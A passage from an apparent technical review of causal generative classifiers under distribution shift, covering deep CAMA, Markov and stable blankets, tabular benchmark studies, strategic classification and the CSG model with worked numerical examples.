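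Treating a child as a co-parent lowers accuracy because the classifier no longer uses it as direct evidence of the label. Suppose two symptoms each equal 2y plus independent noise with standard deviation 1. A classifier that uses both is right 92% of the time. If the modeller treats the first symptom as a co-parent, the model uses it only to help predict the second, but the first symptom adds nothing to that prediction once the label is known. This leaves the classifier with only the second symptom, and its accuracy drops to 84%.

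Treating a co-parent as a child is less damaging in principle. The model could use the latent variable z to capture the dependence between the misplaced column and the real children, and Bayes' rule would then give the same answer as before. But the model has to learn from the data a relationship that a correct graph would have built in, and what it learns may not hold for values outside the training range.

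A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper asked whether there was any way to detect a wrong graph afterwards. The paper recommends working closely with domain experts and carefully evaluating the algorithms that infer graphs from data. The graph also suggests a partial check. It implies that co-parents are independent of the label, so a supposed co-parent that correlates with the label is a warning. It might be a misplaced child, or a real co-parent linked to the label by an unrecorded variable, as smoking links aspirin to the label.

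Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, show how such a check works on a physical device built for causal experiments, a tunnel with a coloured light source and several light sensors. The partial graph published with the device suggests that readings from different sensors of the same type should be independent once the colour setting is known. Statistical tests rejected this in most of the training conditions. The graph therefore probably leaves something out, and the researchers suspect a hidden common cause, such as background light.

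### Parents alone or the whole Markov blanket

Tople, Sharma and Nori (2020), in *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning*, reject the use of children altogether and define a causal model as one that predicts the label from its parents only. Their main interest is privacy. An attacker can more easily work out whose records a model was trained on if the model behaves differently on those records than on other data. They argue that a model built on the Markov blanket is not robust, because an intervention on the children breaks their correlation with the label. The relation between the parents and the label survives any intervention on the features.

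Deep CAMA allows for the danger by modelling it with m. How serious the danger is depends on which interventions are possible. The table below gives the accuracy of the rule 8(x − c) − 8 in the numerical example after various direct changes to x. The label has no recorded parents in this example, so a classifier restricted to parents can only guess.

| Direct change to x | Parents alone | Rule using x and c |
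|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 98% |
| Add 1 to every row | 50% | 75% |
| Add 2 to every row | 50% | 51% |
| Add 2 under label 0, subtract 2 under label 1 | 50% | 2% |

The classifier that uses the child is at least as accurate in every row when the changes ignore the label, even without m. It does far worse than guessing when someone uses the label to choose the changes. Tople and colleagues consider this worst case, while Zhang and colleagues assume manipulations that do not depend on the class. Tople and colleagues concede that predicting a disease from its symptoms may require children. They note that such a model implicitly assumes that nobody will intervene on the symptoms and that all the causes of the symptoms are observed.

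The second condition matters even if nobody manipulates the children. *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* (2023) points out that a classifier based on parents is unaffected by unobserved variables elsewhere in the system, whereas one based on the Markov blanket is accurate and robust when every variable in the blanket is observed. Suppose the table has no column for c, which had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in training. The best rule based on x alone then gives odds of about 830 to 1 for label 1 when x = 5.2. If x is high only because c has risen to 5, this rule is confidently wrong, which could happen every spring at a clinic that doesn't record allergies.

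Experiments by Tople and colleagues partly support the view that the amount of data matters more than the choice of features. They generated data from four known networks, then changed the distribution of the inputs while keeping the relation between the label and its parents. On data from one of these networks, a neural network using all the columns overfitted when the dataset was small, but from about 10,000 rows onwards the shift reduced its accuracy by the same amount as the parents-only model's. The label in that data was an X-ray report, which has a parent but no children, so the comparison shows that a neural network can learn to rely on the parent but does not settle the dispute about children.

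Restricting a model to parents can also make its predictions less precise when nothing shifts. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, show an example in which predictions from all the variables became biased in a new environment. Predictions from the parents stayed unbiased but were less precise in both the old and new environments. They propose an intermediate set of features, the stable blanket, which contains the parents, the children that no intervention can affect, and the co-parents of those children.

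In the lung cancer example, suppose that patients may take cough suppressants but that nothing directly alters their fatigue. The stable blanket then excludes coughing, and also allergy, which was only useful for interpreting the cough. It includes fatigue, unless coughing makes patients tired by keeping them awake. In that case, an intervention on coughing also affects fatigue, so the stable blanket excludes fatigue too.

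Kühne and colleagues proved that, under every intervention their model permits, the best predictor based on the stable blanket has an expected error no higher than the best predictor based on parents. The children in the stable blanket add information whose relationship to the label cannot change. Kühne and colleagues then considered an opponent who sees the predictor before choosing an intervention, such as a driver who changes the details of a car to get a cheaper insurance quote. The stable blanket is still at least as good as the parents if the opponent wants to maximise the predictor's error, or to push the prediction up or down at some cost, but the parents can be better if the opponent has other aims.

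The choice between these approaches comes down to what may change and what has to stay the same:

| Features used | What must stay the same | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | p(y\|a) | How common each value of a is; anything about x and c |
| Whole Markov blanket | p(y\|a) and p(x\|y, c) | How common the values of a and c are |
| Whole Markov blanket with m (deep CAMA) | p(y\|a) and p(x\|y, c, z, m) | The same, plus direct changes to x that m can represent and that ignore the label |
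| Stable blanket | p(y\|a) and the mechanisms of the children it keeps | How common the values of a and c are; anything about the excluded children |

The table assumes that every variable in the relevant set is recorded. It lists changes in *a* because the formulas still hold under them, although Zhang and colleagues do not count them as valid manipulations.

The stable blanket can be too cautious. Kühne and colleagues give an example with two features and a label that is 0 or 1 equally often. An opponent controls the second feature. The first feature copies the label exactly when the second is 0, and with a 10% chance of error when the second is 1. Because the first feature depends on one that the opponent controls, the stable blanket excludes both, and its predictor always predicts 50%, with an average squared error of 0.25. A classifier that uses both features has an error of at most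 0.09 whatever the opponent does. Deep CAMA also relies on the fact that a child can remain informative after a manipulation, but it has to learn from the data how much information is left.

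## Does causal structure help on real tables?

Zhang and colleagues tested the tabular deep CAMA only on data they generated from a known graph. The evidence from real tables comes from other models, and most of it concerns the simpler question of whether a classifier performs better under new conditions when it uses only the columns with a particular causal role.

### Sixteen tasks with natural shifts

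Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared classifiers on 16 real tasks, including predicting income, voting, diabetes and hospital readmission. Fourteen of the tasks come from Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt (2023), *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. Each table covers several domains, such as racial groups in the diabetes table. Nastl and Hardt trained each classifier on some domains and tested it on one left out of training.

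Nobody knows the true causal graph for such data, so Nastl and Hardt assigned each column a role by consulting published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner. They called a column causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. The wider set of arguably causal columns also includes those that the label may also affect and those whose influence on the label is plausible but uncertain. A column is anti-causal if the label almost certainly affects it and it is hard to argue that the column affects the label.

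Only four of the diabetes table's 25 columns counted as causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis also changes how people live. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

For each set of columns, Nastl and Hardt tuned boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift, about 42,000 models in all. Allowing for error bars, classifiers that used every column were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, both in the training domains and in the new one. Classifiers that used the arguably causal columns were more accurate than those that used the strictly causal ones in all 16 tasks. In seven tasks, the causal columns carried so little information that the classifier mostly predicted the most common label.

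Leaving columns out did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less between domains with all the columns than with only the causal ones. The drop was smaller with the causal columns only in predicting hospital deaths, where the classifier always gave the majority answer and so kept its accuracy steadier. The size of the advantage varied by task, with results for the different sets of columns within about one percentage point of each other on diabetes and much further apart on income.

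Five tasks had anti-causal columns. Models that used only these columns did no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding these columns to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. This may be because the labels are rare. Suppose 15% of people have a disease and two independent clues each triple the odds. Either clue alone raises the probability to 35%, so the best guess is still "healthy", but both together raise it to 61%.

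This result supports deep CAMA's use of the label's children over the parents-only models that Tople and colleagues defend. But Nastl and Hardt gave all the columns to ordinary classifiers as a single input, without a separate model for each causal role, so they did not test deep CAMA itself.

They also checked whether their own mistakes in assigning roles explained the outcome. Removing causal columns one at a time did not help, and neither did 500 random sets of columns per task, apart from a few exceptions in one task. In that task, which was to predict whether a student would answer a question correctly, the classifier did better in the new domain without the column for the skill being tested, even though that skill is one of the clearest causes in the study. Algorithms that infer causes from data were no better. One of them, the PC algorithm, found causes in only 4 of 14 tasks, and it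 listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of their unemployment.

### Why every column can help even under shift

In theory, a predictor based on the label's causal parents has the smallest worst-case error when interventions on the other variables can be arbitrarily large. This holds only if the table records every parent and the mechanism producing the label stays the same. Even then, it does not guarantee good accuracy in the next domain.

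Real shifts may be too mild for the worst case to matter. In the shape-and-background example, a classifier using both cues stayed ahead of shape alone until the background's agreement with the label fell from 95% to below 80%. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, simulated a similar case with a numerical target. In simplified form,

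y = a + k·r + noise,

where a is the causal column, r stands for the other columns, and k is 1 in training. The predictor using everything won when k stayed at 1 and lost when k became −1. The formula also gives the point at which the advantage changes hands. If a and r are independent and average zero, relying on r adds an error proportional to (1 − k)², while ignoring r adds one proportional to k². Dropping the other columns therefore pays only once their influence has fallen below half its original strength.

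Many of the shifts in these benchmarks are small. Gardner and colleagues found that CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, fell from 84.9% to 82.5% when predicting who receives food stamps. Several methods fell from 74.5% to 43.1% on a home-equity credit task in the same collection, but Nastl and Hardt did not include that task among their 16.

The other difficulty is that a table may omit some causes of the label. Suppose that smoking and an unrecorded workplace exposure both cause a disease. Among smokers, 20% have the disease at one hospital and 50% at another, where the exposure is more common. A classifier trained only on smoking at the first hospital predicts that every smoker is healthy, so its accuracy among smokers falls from 80% to 50% at the second. Suppose the table also includes a blood test that is right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy patients. At the first hospital, a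 positive result raises a smoker's odds of disease from 1:4 to 9:4, so the classifier learns to predict what the test shows and is right 90% of the time at both hospitals. Including the test result, which is an effect of the disease, protects the classifier against a change in the unrecorded cause.

Machlanski and colleagues found signs of this in Nastl and Hardt's own plots of how much each column's relation to the label changed between domains. In the three tasks where using all columns had the largest advantage, several columns labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, had some of the largest changes, while many non-causal columns barely changed. Either the roles were wrong or there were unrecorded confounders.

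Both teams agree that the tables do not meet the theory's assumptions. Nastl and Hardt say the burden of proof is on proponents of causal methods to produce real benchmarks where those methods succeed. Machlanski and colleagues fault the study for counting columns as causal without first checking that their relation to the label was stable. But that check needs data from several domains, and causal knowledge was supposed to help when no such data exist. A column that passes the check is also useful whether or not it is a cause.

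### A separate model for each role

Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, came closer to testing deep CAMA's design on real tables. They study semi-supervised learning, in which only a few rows have labels. They train a separate generative network for each factor of the causal graph, use these networks to generate artificial labelled rows, and train an ordinary classifier on the real and artificial rows together.

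The graph determines whether unlabelled rows can help. If the table contains only parents of the label, unlabelled rows improve the estimate of p(a), which by the principle of independent mechanisms tells us nothing about p(y|a). With children in the table, unlabelled rows also show how the children depend on the other columns:

p(x|a, c) = Σ p(x|y, c) p(y|a), summing over the labels y.

Both factors on the right are needed for prediction, so a better estimate of the left-hand side constrains them.

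On simulated data with the same graph as the tabular deep CAMA, a classifier trained on 40 labelled rows was 70.3% accurate. Adding 10,000 unlabelled rows raised accuracy by 22.1 points when the networks for the label and its children were trained together, and by 10.5 points when they were trained separately. Labelling all 10,000 rows would have raised it by 27.7 points. When the table contained only the label's parents, the unlabelled rows added 0.2 points, as the theory predicts.

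The gains were much smaller on real data. Moore and colleagues used two tables, one of breast tumours and one of protein measurements from cells, with ten labelled rows each, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

| Method | Breast tumours | Cell proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Ten labelled rows only (accuracy) | 91.9% | 74.2% |
| Separately trained causal networks (gain) | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| Jointly trained causal networks (gain) | +1.7 | +0.3 |
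| Best non-causal rival (gain) | +1.7 or less | +2.0 |
| All labels known (gain) | +4.5 | +6.4 |

The non-causal methods gained at most 0.3 points on the tumours, well below the limit in the table, and one of them narrowly beat the causal networks on the proteins. The gains also varied between splits by more than their average size. Joint training, which was much better in the simulations, had almost no benefit on the proteins. Moore and colleagues suspect that the label is the reason. They created it by splitting a continuous measurement at its median, so the other measurements may hardly change where the label does. The experiment supports the idea that separate models can reduce the number of labels needed, but it doesn't show that they make a classifier robust, because it did not involve a shift.

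### What a Markov blanket is worth when it must be estimated

For the tumour table, an algorithm had to find the Markov blanket from the data. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) measured how much this step worsens predictions. They use "Markov boundary" to mean the smallest Markov blanket. They generated 3,450 tables from random causal graphs, each with 1,000 rows and between 40 and 1,000 columns, and predicted a numerical target. Training and test rows came from the same distribution, so the study is about learning from limited data.

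Every method had lower prediction error with only the columns in the true Markov blanket than with all the columns. The table gives the median reduction. TabPFN and TabICL are pretrained networks that read a whole table at once.

| Method | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 35% |
| Ordinary neural network | 24% |
| TabICL | 18% |
| TabPFN | 12% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 4% |
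| LASSO regression | 2% |

XGBoost and LASSO gained little because they already select columns during training. For the other methods, the gain was largest on wide tables where most columns were redundant.

In ordinary linear regression, leaving out irrelevant columns helps because each column needs a coefficient, and estimating it from limited data adds error. With n training rows, p columns that include the Markov blanket, and noise of variance σ², the expected squared error exceeds the unavoidable minimum by σ²p/(n − p − 1). With 1,000 rows, using 400 columns adds 67% of the noise variance, while using only the 40 that matter adds 4%. The extra columns would do no harm with unlimited data.

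Finding the blanket proved difficult. The GES algorithm completed only 9.4% of the tasks with 80 columns and none with 100. Grow-Shrink and HITON-MB reached 200 columns, which is about where the true blanket starts to help most. The table shows how these two performed at that size and how often using their selected columns beat using all the columns.

| | Grow-Shrink | HITON-MB |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the blanket found | 75% | 49% |
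| Share of selected columns that belong to it | 57% | 82% |
| Beats all columns, ridge regression | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| Beats all columns, XGBoost | 77.9% | 55.8% |
| Beats all columns, TabPFN | 37.4% | 1.1% |

Wan and colleagues conclude that estimated Markov blankets rarely beat the full table. That is fair for TabPFN, but it understates how often blankets estimated with Grow-Shrink beat the full table for ridge regression at this width.

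HITON-MB selected fewer wrong columns but still predicted worse, because omitting a column from the blanket can harm prediction much more than including an unnecessary one. In linear regression, an unnecessary column adds about σ²/n to the error, which shrinks as the number of rows n grows. But omitting a column from the blanket loses information that the remaining columns may be unable to replace, however many rows there are. The usual score for graph recovery weights both mistakes equally, so an algorithm can score well and still choose poor columns for prediction. Wan and colleagues estimate that a selection must contain roughly 80% of the blanket before TabPFN benefits.

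For prediction, then, it is better to aim for a somewhat larger set that is sure to include the blanket than for the exact blanket. That set should include the co-parents. Wan and colleagues report that selecting only parents and children lowered TabPFN's performance by 10.8 to 20.9 percentage points in tables of 200 to 800 columns, which supports including co-parents in deep CAMA.

### A network trained on many causal models

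TabPFN makes a different use of causal generative models, one that spares the user from supplying or estimating a graph. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TAFFY*, describe the procedure that such models share:

1. Draw a random causal model, with its own graph and equations, and generate a table from it.
2. Choose one column as the label and divide the rows into a support set, which keeps its labels, and a query set, whose labels are hidden.
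3. Train a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the hidden labels from the support set and the query inputs.
4. Repeat with a very large number of tables.

For a new real table, the network takes the labelled rows and the unlabelled ones as input and predicts the missing labels without any change to its weights. In effect, training teaches it to approximate

p(y|x, S) = Σ p(y|x, φ) p(φ|x, S),

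where S is the support set and the sum runs over possible causal models φ, each weighted by how plausible it is given the data. The network never outputs a graph. It also doesn't neutralise nuisance factors by itself. If support and query rows always come from the same distribution in training, the best prediction uses every correlation in the support set, including spurious ones.

Some versions therefore simulate shifts. Drift-Resilient TabPFN (2024) trains on causal models whose mechanisms change over time. It also receives the order of the time periods the rows come from, so it can learn to extrapolate to later periods.

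Half of TAFFY's training tables combine rows from up to four related environments. Some environments change how often particular labels or inputs occur. Others intervene on non-label columns, either by setting a column's value from outside or by changing how it responds to its causes. The network isn't told which environment a row belongs to.

The table gives average accuracy ranks among 21 methods on two large collections of classification tasks. An average rank of 1 would mean that a method was the most accurate on every task.

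| Method | TALENT | TabArena |
|---|---|---|
| TAFFY | 3.73 | 4.45 |
| TabICLv2 | 4.59 | 5.88 |
| TabPFN 3 | 4.62 | 4.73 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 10.70 | 10.78 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 11.81 | 11.03 |
| TabR (neural network) | 11.12 | 12.12 |
| TabM (neural network) | 11.56 | 13.00 |

TAFFY also ranked first on the four other classification collections and all five regression collections. The strongest models of this type share most of its lead over boosted trees and ordinary networks. To isolate the effect of the simulated environments, Li, Song and colleagues compared versions of their model with four competing pretrained models on TALENT. Adding the environments improved the average rank from 2.40 to 2.17. Mixing environments within one table worked better than giving each table a single environment, which suggests that the network learns from the differences between environments.

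These ranks measure accuracy on general collections of tables and don't isolate performance under shift. TAFFY also isn't trained on the hardest case, where a classifier must label data from a new environment, such as a new hospital, without any labelled rows from it. In TAFFY's training, the support and query sets both mix data from the same environments.

Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, tested models of this type on eight large real tables with natural shifts, such as flight data where the model must predict delays in a later year. Recent versions, including TabPFN 3.5, generally improved as they received more labelled rows. Rubachev and colleagues didn't compare them directly with boosted trees and ordinary networks, which can handle about ten times as many rows.

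They then made the shift more severe on three of the tables. For flight delays, they kept only training flights from March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and tested on flights from 2024. Giving TabPFN 3.5 some labelled flights from 2023 helped considerably, but as they added more flights from 2020, its accuracy on the 2024 flights eventually fell. An ordinary network that used the 2023 flights only to choose its settings and decide when to stop training was generally steadier, and improved with more 2020 flights.

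Ordinary networks had the same problem when Rubachev and colleagues chose the networks' settings using data from the training period. On three tables, performance kept improving on data from that period while worsening on later data. Boosted trees were less affected. Collecting more rows can therefore make a classifier fit the old conditions too closely, even if the extra rows would eventually correct the small-sample errors that may explain deep CAMA's advantage on synthetic data.

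### When people change their features to get a decision

The domains in these studies differ for reasons unrelated to the classifier, but a bank's applicants may change their details in response to how the bank decides. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) studies when causal features protect a classifier in this situation. In its loan example, income affects whether someone repays. Education predicts repayment without affecting it, because an unrecorded factor, social background, influences both.

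Each rejected applicant makes the lowest-cost change that would get the loan, if its cost is within a budget δ. Someone who raises their income also becomes more likely to repay. Someone who gains a qualification is also approved if the bank rewards education, but is no more likely to repay.

Suppose an applicant repays if income plus background is at least 1, where background is 0 or 1 and the bank can't see it. Applicants with incomes between 0 and 1 then repay only if their background is 1. If the bank requires an income of 1 and applicants can raise theirs by up to 1, everyone in this range raises their income to 1 and repays. Those who remain below the threshold had incomes under 0 and would have defaulted, so the bank makes no errors. If applicants could raise their incomes by only 0.4, the bank would still wrongly reject those with incomes between 0 and 0.6 and a background of 1.

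Góis and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It requires that the unrecorded factor matter only within a limited range and that people have large enough budgets to leave that range. The classifier then stays optimal if budgets grow after the bank deploys it. In simulations with one causal and one spurious feature, the best linear classifier gave the spurious feature less and less weight as the budget grew, and eventually none. A classifier that used both features did badly when applicants had larger budgets than it was designed for.

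If the unrecorded factor matters everywhere, errors are unavoidable. A classifier trained on the causal features before people adapt still has a bounded loss afterwards, but the loss of a classifier that uses spurious features can grow without limit. Góis and colleagues say that features that only correlate with the outcome may remain informative after people adapt, so ignoring them can reduce accuracy here too.

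This is consistent with the results on the 16 real tasks, where nobody changed their data in response to the classifier. It doesn't settle whether a classifier should use the label's children, because the label has none in this graph. It does reverse deep CAMA's treatment of interventions on the label's parents. Zhang and colleagues exclude these from their valid manipulations because they can change the correct label, but a bank wants applicants to make changes that lead them to repay.

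The stricter rule hurts applicants in the short term because the bank approves fewer of them at any given level of income and education. It can benefit them in the long term if defaulting on a loan would harm them enough, since some who would have obtained a loan they couldn't repay now raise their incomes first.

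## CSG: finding the cause of the label from one training domain

A modeller can give each column of a table a causal role, but no dataset records all the causes of a photograph, so a model has to infer them from the pixels. Liu and colleagues designed the Causal Semantic Generative model (CSG) to try to infer these causes from a single training domain. Unlike deep CAMA, CSG allows nuisance factors to be correlated with the label.

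### A hidden cause of both image and label

CSG has two latent variables. The semantic factor s, such as the shape of a piece of furniture, causes both the image x and the label y. The variation factor v, such as the room around the furniture, causes only the image. The model has the factorisation

p(x, y, s, v) = p(y|s) p(x|s, v) p(s, v)

The last factor does not split into p(s)p(v), because desks usually stand in offices and beds in bedrooms.

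In deep CAMA, the label causes the image. Liu and colleagues argue against this with a thought experiment about a photographer who takes a picture of a desk and labels it. Distracting the photographer may lead to a wrong label but doesn't change the picture, so the label does not cause the image. Breaking a sensor in the camera spoils the picture but doesn't change the label, so the image does not cause the label either. Replacing the desk with a bed changes both, so the image and label have a common cause.

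In this argument, y is the label someone wrote down, which may be wrong. If y caused the shape, adding errors to a dataset's labels would change the furniture in the pictures. In the handwriting example, the writer's intention is s, and the label is a record of it. The disagreement with deep CAMA therefore matters little when the labels are accurate.

In many datasets, people assign the labels after seeing only the finished picture, so a broken sensor could change the label. Liu and colleagues reply that people perceive s directly in the picture and derive the label from s. That is reasonable for a clear picture, but someone labeling a blurred one may guess "desk" because the room looks like an office, and CSG has no arrow for the room's influence on the label.

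They also object to deep CAMA's independence assumption, because furniture and rooms are correlated in real photographs. But putting a desk in a bedroom doesn't turn the desk into a bed or the room into an office, so CSG links s and v without an arrow in either direction. Leaving v out of the model would not solve the problem, because the correlation would let information about the room into s.

### Why a fixed mechanism needs a changing inference

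CSG assumes that p(x|s, v) and p(y|s) are the same in every domain and that only p(s, v) changes. Liu and colleagues call this causal invariance and contrast it with inference invariance, the assumption that p(s, v|x) stays the same. Methods that use one feature extractor in every domain, including the invariant risk minimisation of Arjovsky and colleagues, rely on inference invariance.

The two assumptions agree when an image leaves no doubt about its causes. For example, a sharp photograph shows where an object is, no matter how common that position is. The assumptions disagree when an image is ambiguous, such as a scrawl that could be a 3 or a 5.

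Suppose that only an angular 3 or a round 5 could produce the scrawl, and that each would do so equally often. Here s is the intended digit and v is the style. The two digits are equally common at two schools, but their styles differ:

- At the first school, 10% of 3s are angular and 30% of 5s are round. Angular 3s make up 5% of all digits and round 5s make up 15%, so the scrawl is a 5 with probability 75%.
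- At the second school, 30% of 3s are angular and 10% of 5s are round, so the probability falls to 25%.

A digit and a style produce a mark on paper in the same way at both schools, and each digit is as common at one school as at the other. The best reading of the scrawl still changes from 5 to 3, so no single rule for inferring s from x is right at both schools. Even if style and digit were independent, the probability that the scrawl is a 3 would equal the share of angular writing, so it would change with that share.

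Some adaptation methods go further and train a network until its features have the same distribution in both domains. Suppose half the training images but only 20% of the test images show desks. A classifier that labels every training image correctly labels half of them as desks. If the features have the same distribution in the test domain, it also labels half the test images as desks, so it mislabels at least 30% of all test images. CSG avoids this problem because it lets p(s) differ between domains.

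### One encoder, three predictors

The usual ELBO for this model needs an encoder q(s, v|x, y) that takes the label as an input, which is no use for predicting the label. Liu and colleagues get round this using the graph. Once s is known, the image and v add nothing about the label, so an encoder q(s, v|x) that sees only the image is enough, and p(y|s) supplies the label:

q(y|x) = E[p(y|s)], averaging over s drawn from q(s, v|x)

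Training then maximises

log q(y|x) + (1/q(y|x)) · E[p(y|s) · (log p(x|s, v) + log p(s, v) − log q(s, v|x))]

The first term is the ordinary training objective of a discriminative classifier. The second measures how well the model fits the image, giving more weight to values of s that predict the correct label.

CSG needs its decoder only for training, whereas deep Bayes and deep CAMA run theirs for every candidate label at test time. To predict, CSG passes the image through the encoder and computes the label from s. Liu and colleagues built the encoder from a standard network by treating some hidden units as v and later ones as s. After training, CSG therefore works much more like an ordinary network than the earlier generative classifiers do.

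The three versions of the model assume different distributions of s and v in the test domain. The last column shows the figure each would give for the scrawl at the second school if it had learned perfectly from training at the first. The correct figure is 25%.

| Version | Distribution of s and v | Extra data | Probability of a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSG | p(s, v) from training | none | 75% |
| CSG-ind | p(s) p(v) | none | 60% |
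| CSG-DA | a new p̃(s, v) | unlabelled test inputs | 25% |

CSG-ind keeps the training frequencies of each factor but discards the correlation between them. Liu and colleagues call this a cautious choice when the new correlation is unknown, and compare it to a randomised experiment that sets s or v independently of the other. In the shape-and-background example, the background would no longer influence the predicted label.

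Training CSG-ind is awkward because the data still contain the correlation. The method therefore trains an encoder for the independent distribution and reweights its output by p(s, v) / (p(s) p(v)) whenever the objective compares it with training labels. At the first school, 40% of all digits are angular, so the encoder should give the scrawl odds of 60 to 40 in favour of a round 5 over an angular 3. The weights are 0.15/0.30 = 0.5 for a round 5 and 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 for an angular 3. Multiplying the odds by these weights gives 30 to 10, or a 75% probability of a round 5, which matches the training data. At test time, the model leaves out the weights.

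CSG-DA uses the same reweighting but learns the new distribution p̃(s, v) by maximising an ELBO on unlabelled test inputs:

E[log p̃(s, v) + log p(x|s, v) − log q̃(s, v|x)]

Both domains share one decoder, whereas deep CAMA's fine-tuning changes part of it.

### When the data can identify s

Nothing in the training objective names s as the furniture and v as the room. Liu and colleagues prove that the data can settle the matter under these conditions:

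- The image equals f(s, v) plus independent noise, where f is smooth and invertible. Without the noise, an image would determine both factors.
- Different values of s give different label probabilities, g(s).
- The logarithm of p(s, v) and its first two derivatives are bounded, which rules out a deterministic link between s and v.
- The noise is either vanishingly small or has a suitable distribution, such as a Gaussian. In the second case, the proof also requires the noise distribution to be known.
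- The trained model reproduces p(x, y) exactly, which in practice would take unlimited data.

The learned s then contains the same information as the true s, with none of v mixed in. The learned v may still contain some of s, which is harmless because v does not affect the label. The theorem allows s and v to be correlated.

In outline, the proof compares the true model with a trained one that fits the data equally well. Once the effect of the noise is subtracted, both must give every noise-free image the same label probabilities. If the room changes and the desk does not, the true label probabilities stay the same, so the trained model's must too. Different values of the trained model's s would give different probabilities, so its s cannot have changed and therefore contains nothing about the room.

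The argument holds only if the training images show desks in more than one kind of room. If every desk is in an office and every bed is in a bedroom, a model that treats the room as s and the furniture as v fits the images and labels exactly as well as the correct model. Given a picture of a desk in a bedroom, the correct model predicts "desk" and the other predicts "bed", and more training data of the same kind would never show which is right.

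A few exceptions are enough in theory, because a model that predicts the label from the room mislabels them and so fails to fit the data. In practice, they may be too few to matter. If one desk in 1,000 stands in a bedroom and one bed in 1,000 in an office, a training set with 1,000 of each contains about two exceptions, which a large network can memorise.

The condition on g limits how many dimensions s can have. With two classes, g(s) amounts to one probability, and any continuous function from a space of several dimensions to a single number gives some different points the same value. So s could have only one dimension. With 12 classes, the limit would be 11. Liu and colleagues used 50 dimensions for s in their two-class experiment and 256 in one with 12 classes, so the theorem does not cover the models they tested.

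It also limits CSG's advantage over discriminative training. If the image shows s clearly, the true p(y|x) equals p(y|s) and does not depend on the room. An ordinary classifier would learn this too, given unlimited data that include desks in bedrooms. With unlimited data, CSG has an advantage only when the image leaves doubt about s, as the scrawl does, because CSG can then replace the training correlation with another one.

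### Reading the error bound

A second theorem limits how far CSG's predictions can be from the best possible ones in a new domain. It assumes that the model has identified s, and it holds to leading order in the noise:

average squared error ≤ σ⁴ · F⁴ · G² · D

The error on the left is the difference between the model's label probabilities and the ideal ones. On the right:

- σ² is the variance of the noise in the image. Halving σ makes the bound 16 times smaller.
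- F is the fastest rate at which the inferred factors change as the image changes. It is large if very different scenes can produce nearly identical images.
- G is the fastest rate at which the label probabilities change with s.
- D is the Fisher divergence, which measures how much the distribution of s and v has changed. It is the average squared difference between the gradients of log p̃(s, v) and log p(s, v) in the test domain.

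To see how D behaves, suppose that s and v are single numbers, each normally distributed with variance 1, and that their correlation in training is 0.9. The formula that Liu and colleagues give for Gaussian distributions then produces these values:

| Correlation in the test domain | D for CSG | D for CSG-ind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, as in training | 0 | 8.5 |
| 0 | 81 | 0 |
| −0.9 (reversed) | 180 | 8.5 |

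CSG-ind has a much smaller bound than CSG when the correlation disappears or reverses, but a larger one when nothing changes. The trade-off is the same as in the shape-and-background example. For CSG, D also grows quickly with the training correlation. If that correlation were 0.99 instead of 0.9, CSG's value in the middle row would be about 9,800.

The bound is most reassuring when σ is small, but then the image nearly determines s, inference invariance is nearly correct, and choosing a new distribution for s and v makes little difference.

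### Shifted digits

Liu and colleagues first tested CSG on telling 0s from 1s in MNIST. They moved each 0 in the training set about five pixels to the left and each 1 about five pixels to the right, with a standard deviation of one pixel. One test set had centred digits, and the other had digits moved left or right at random, regardless of the label, with a standard deviation of two pixels.

The table gives average accuracy over ten runs. The merged model, CSGz, is an ablation with a single latent variable that influences both image and label.

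| Method | Centred digits | Randomly shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 42.9% | 47.8% |
| CNBB (causal discriminative method) | 54.7% | 59.2% |
| Merged model | 53.0% | 54.8% |
| CSG | 81.4% | 61.7% |
| CSG-ind | 82.6% | 62.3% |
| Best rival adaptation method | 41.9% | 46.3% |
| Merged model, adapted | 78.0% | 68.1% |
| CSG-DA | 97.6% | 72.0% |

The ordinary network had learned to classify digits by their position and was less accurate than random guessing. The rival adaptation methods did no better, although they had access to the unlabelled test digits. Liu and colleagues suggest that adaptation reinforced the misleading position feature.

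CSG did far better, but the identification theorem does not explain why. A 0 would land to the right of centre only if its shift were five standard deviations from the average, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws. The training set has only 12,665 digits, so position almost certainly predicts every label in it, as in the example of desks that always stand in offices. Liu and colleagues' slides give "all 0s on the left and all 1s on the right" as an example where identification is impossible.

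The CSG paper argues that each digit's position varies enough for the model to identify s. Position does vary, but the two digits' ranges do not overlap, so a model that treats position as s would fit the training data equally well. CSG's success here must come from something else, such as its architecture or the need to reconstruct the whole digit.

A classifier that ignored position should do about equally well on both test sets, but CSG's accuracy fell from 81.4% on the first to 61.7% on the second. This suggests that the separation was incomplete and position still influenced s. Alternatively, the encoder may have worked poorly on positions absent from the training data, since it was a fully connected network with no built-in tolerance for shifts in position.

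In the ablation, the model with separate variables scored 28 points higher on centred digits than the merged model. But the merged model had only 50 latent dimensions, whereas CSG had 50 for s and 100 for v, so the models also differed in how much they could represent. The adapted merged model varied much more between runs than CSG-DA, with a standard deviation on centred digits of 27.2 points compared with 4.0.

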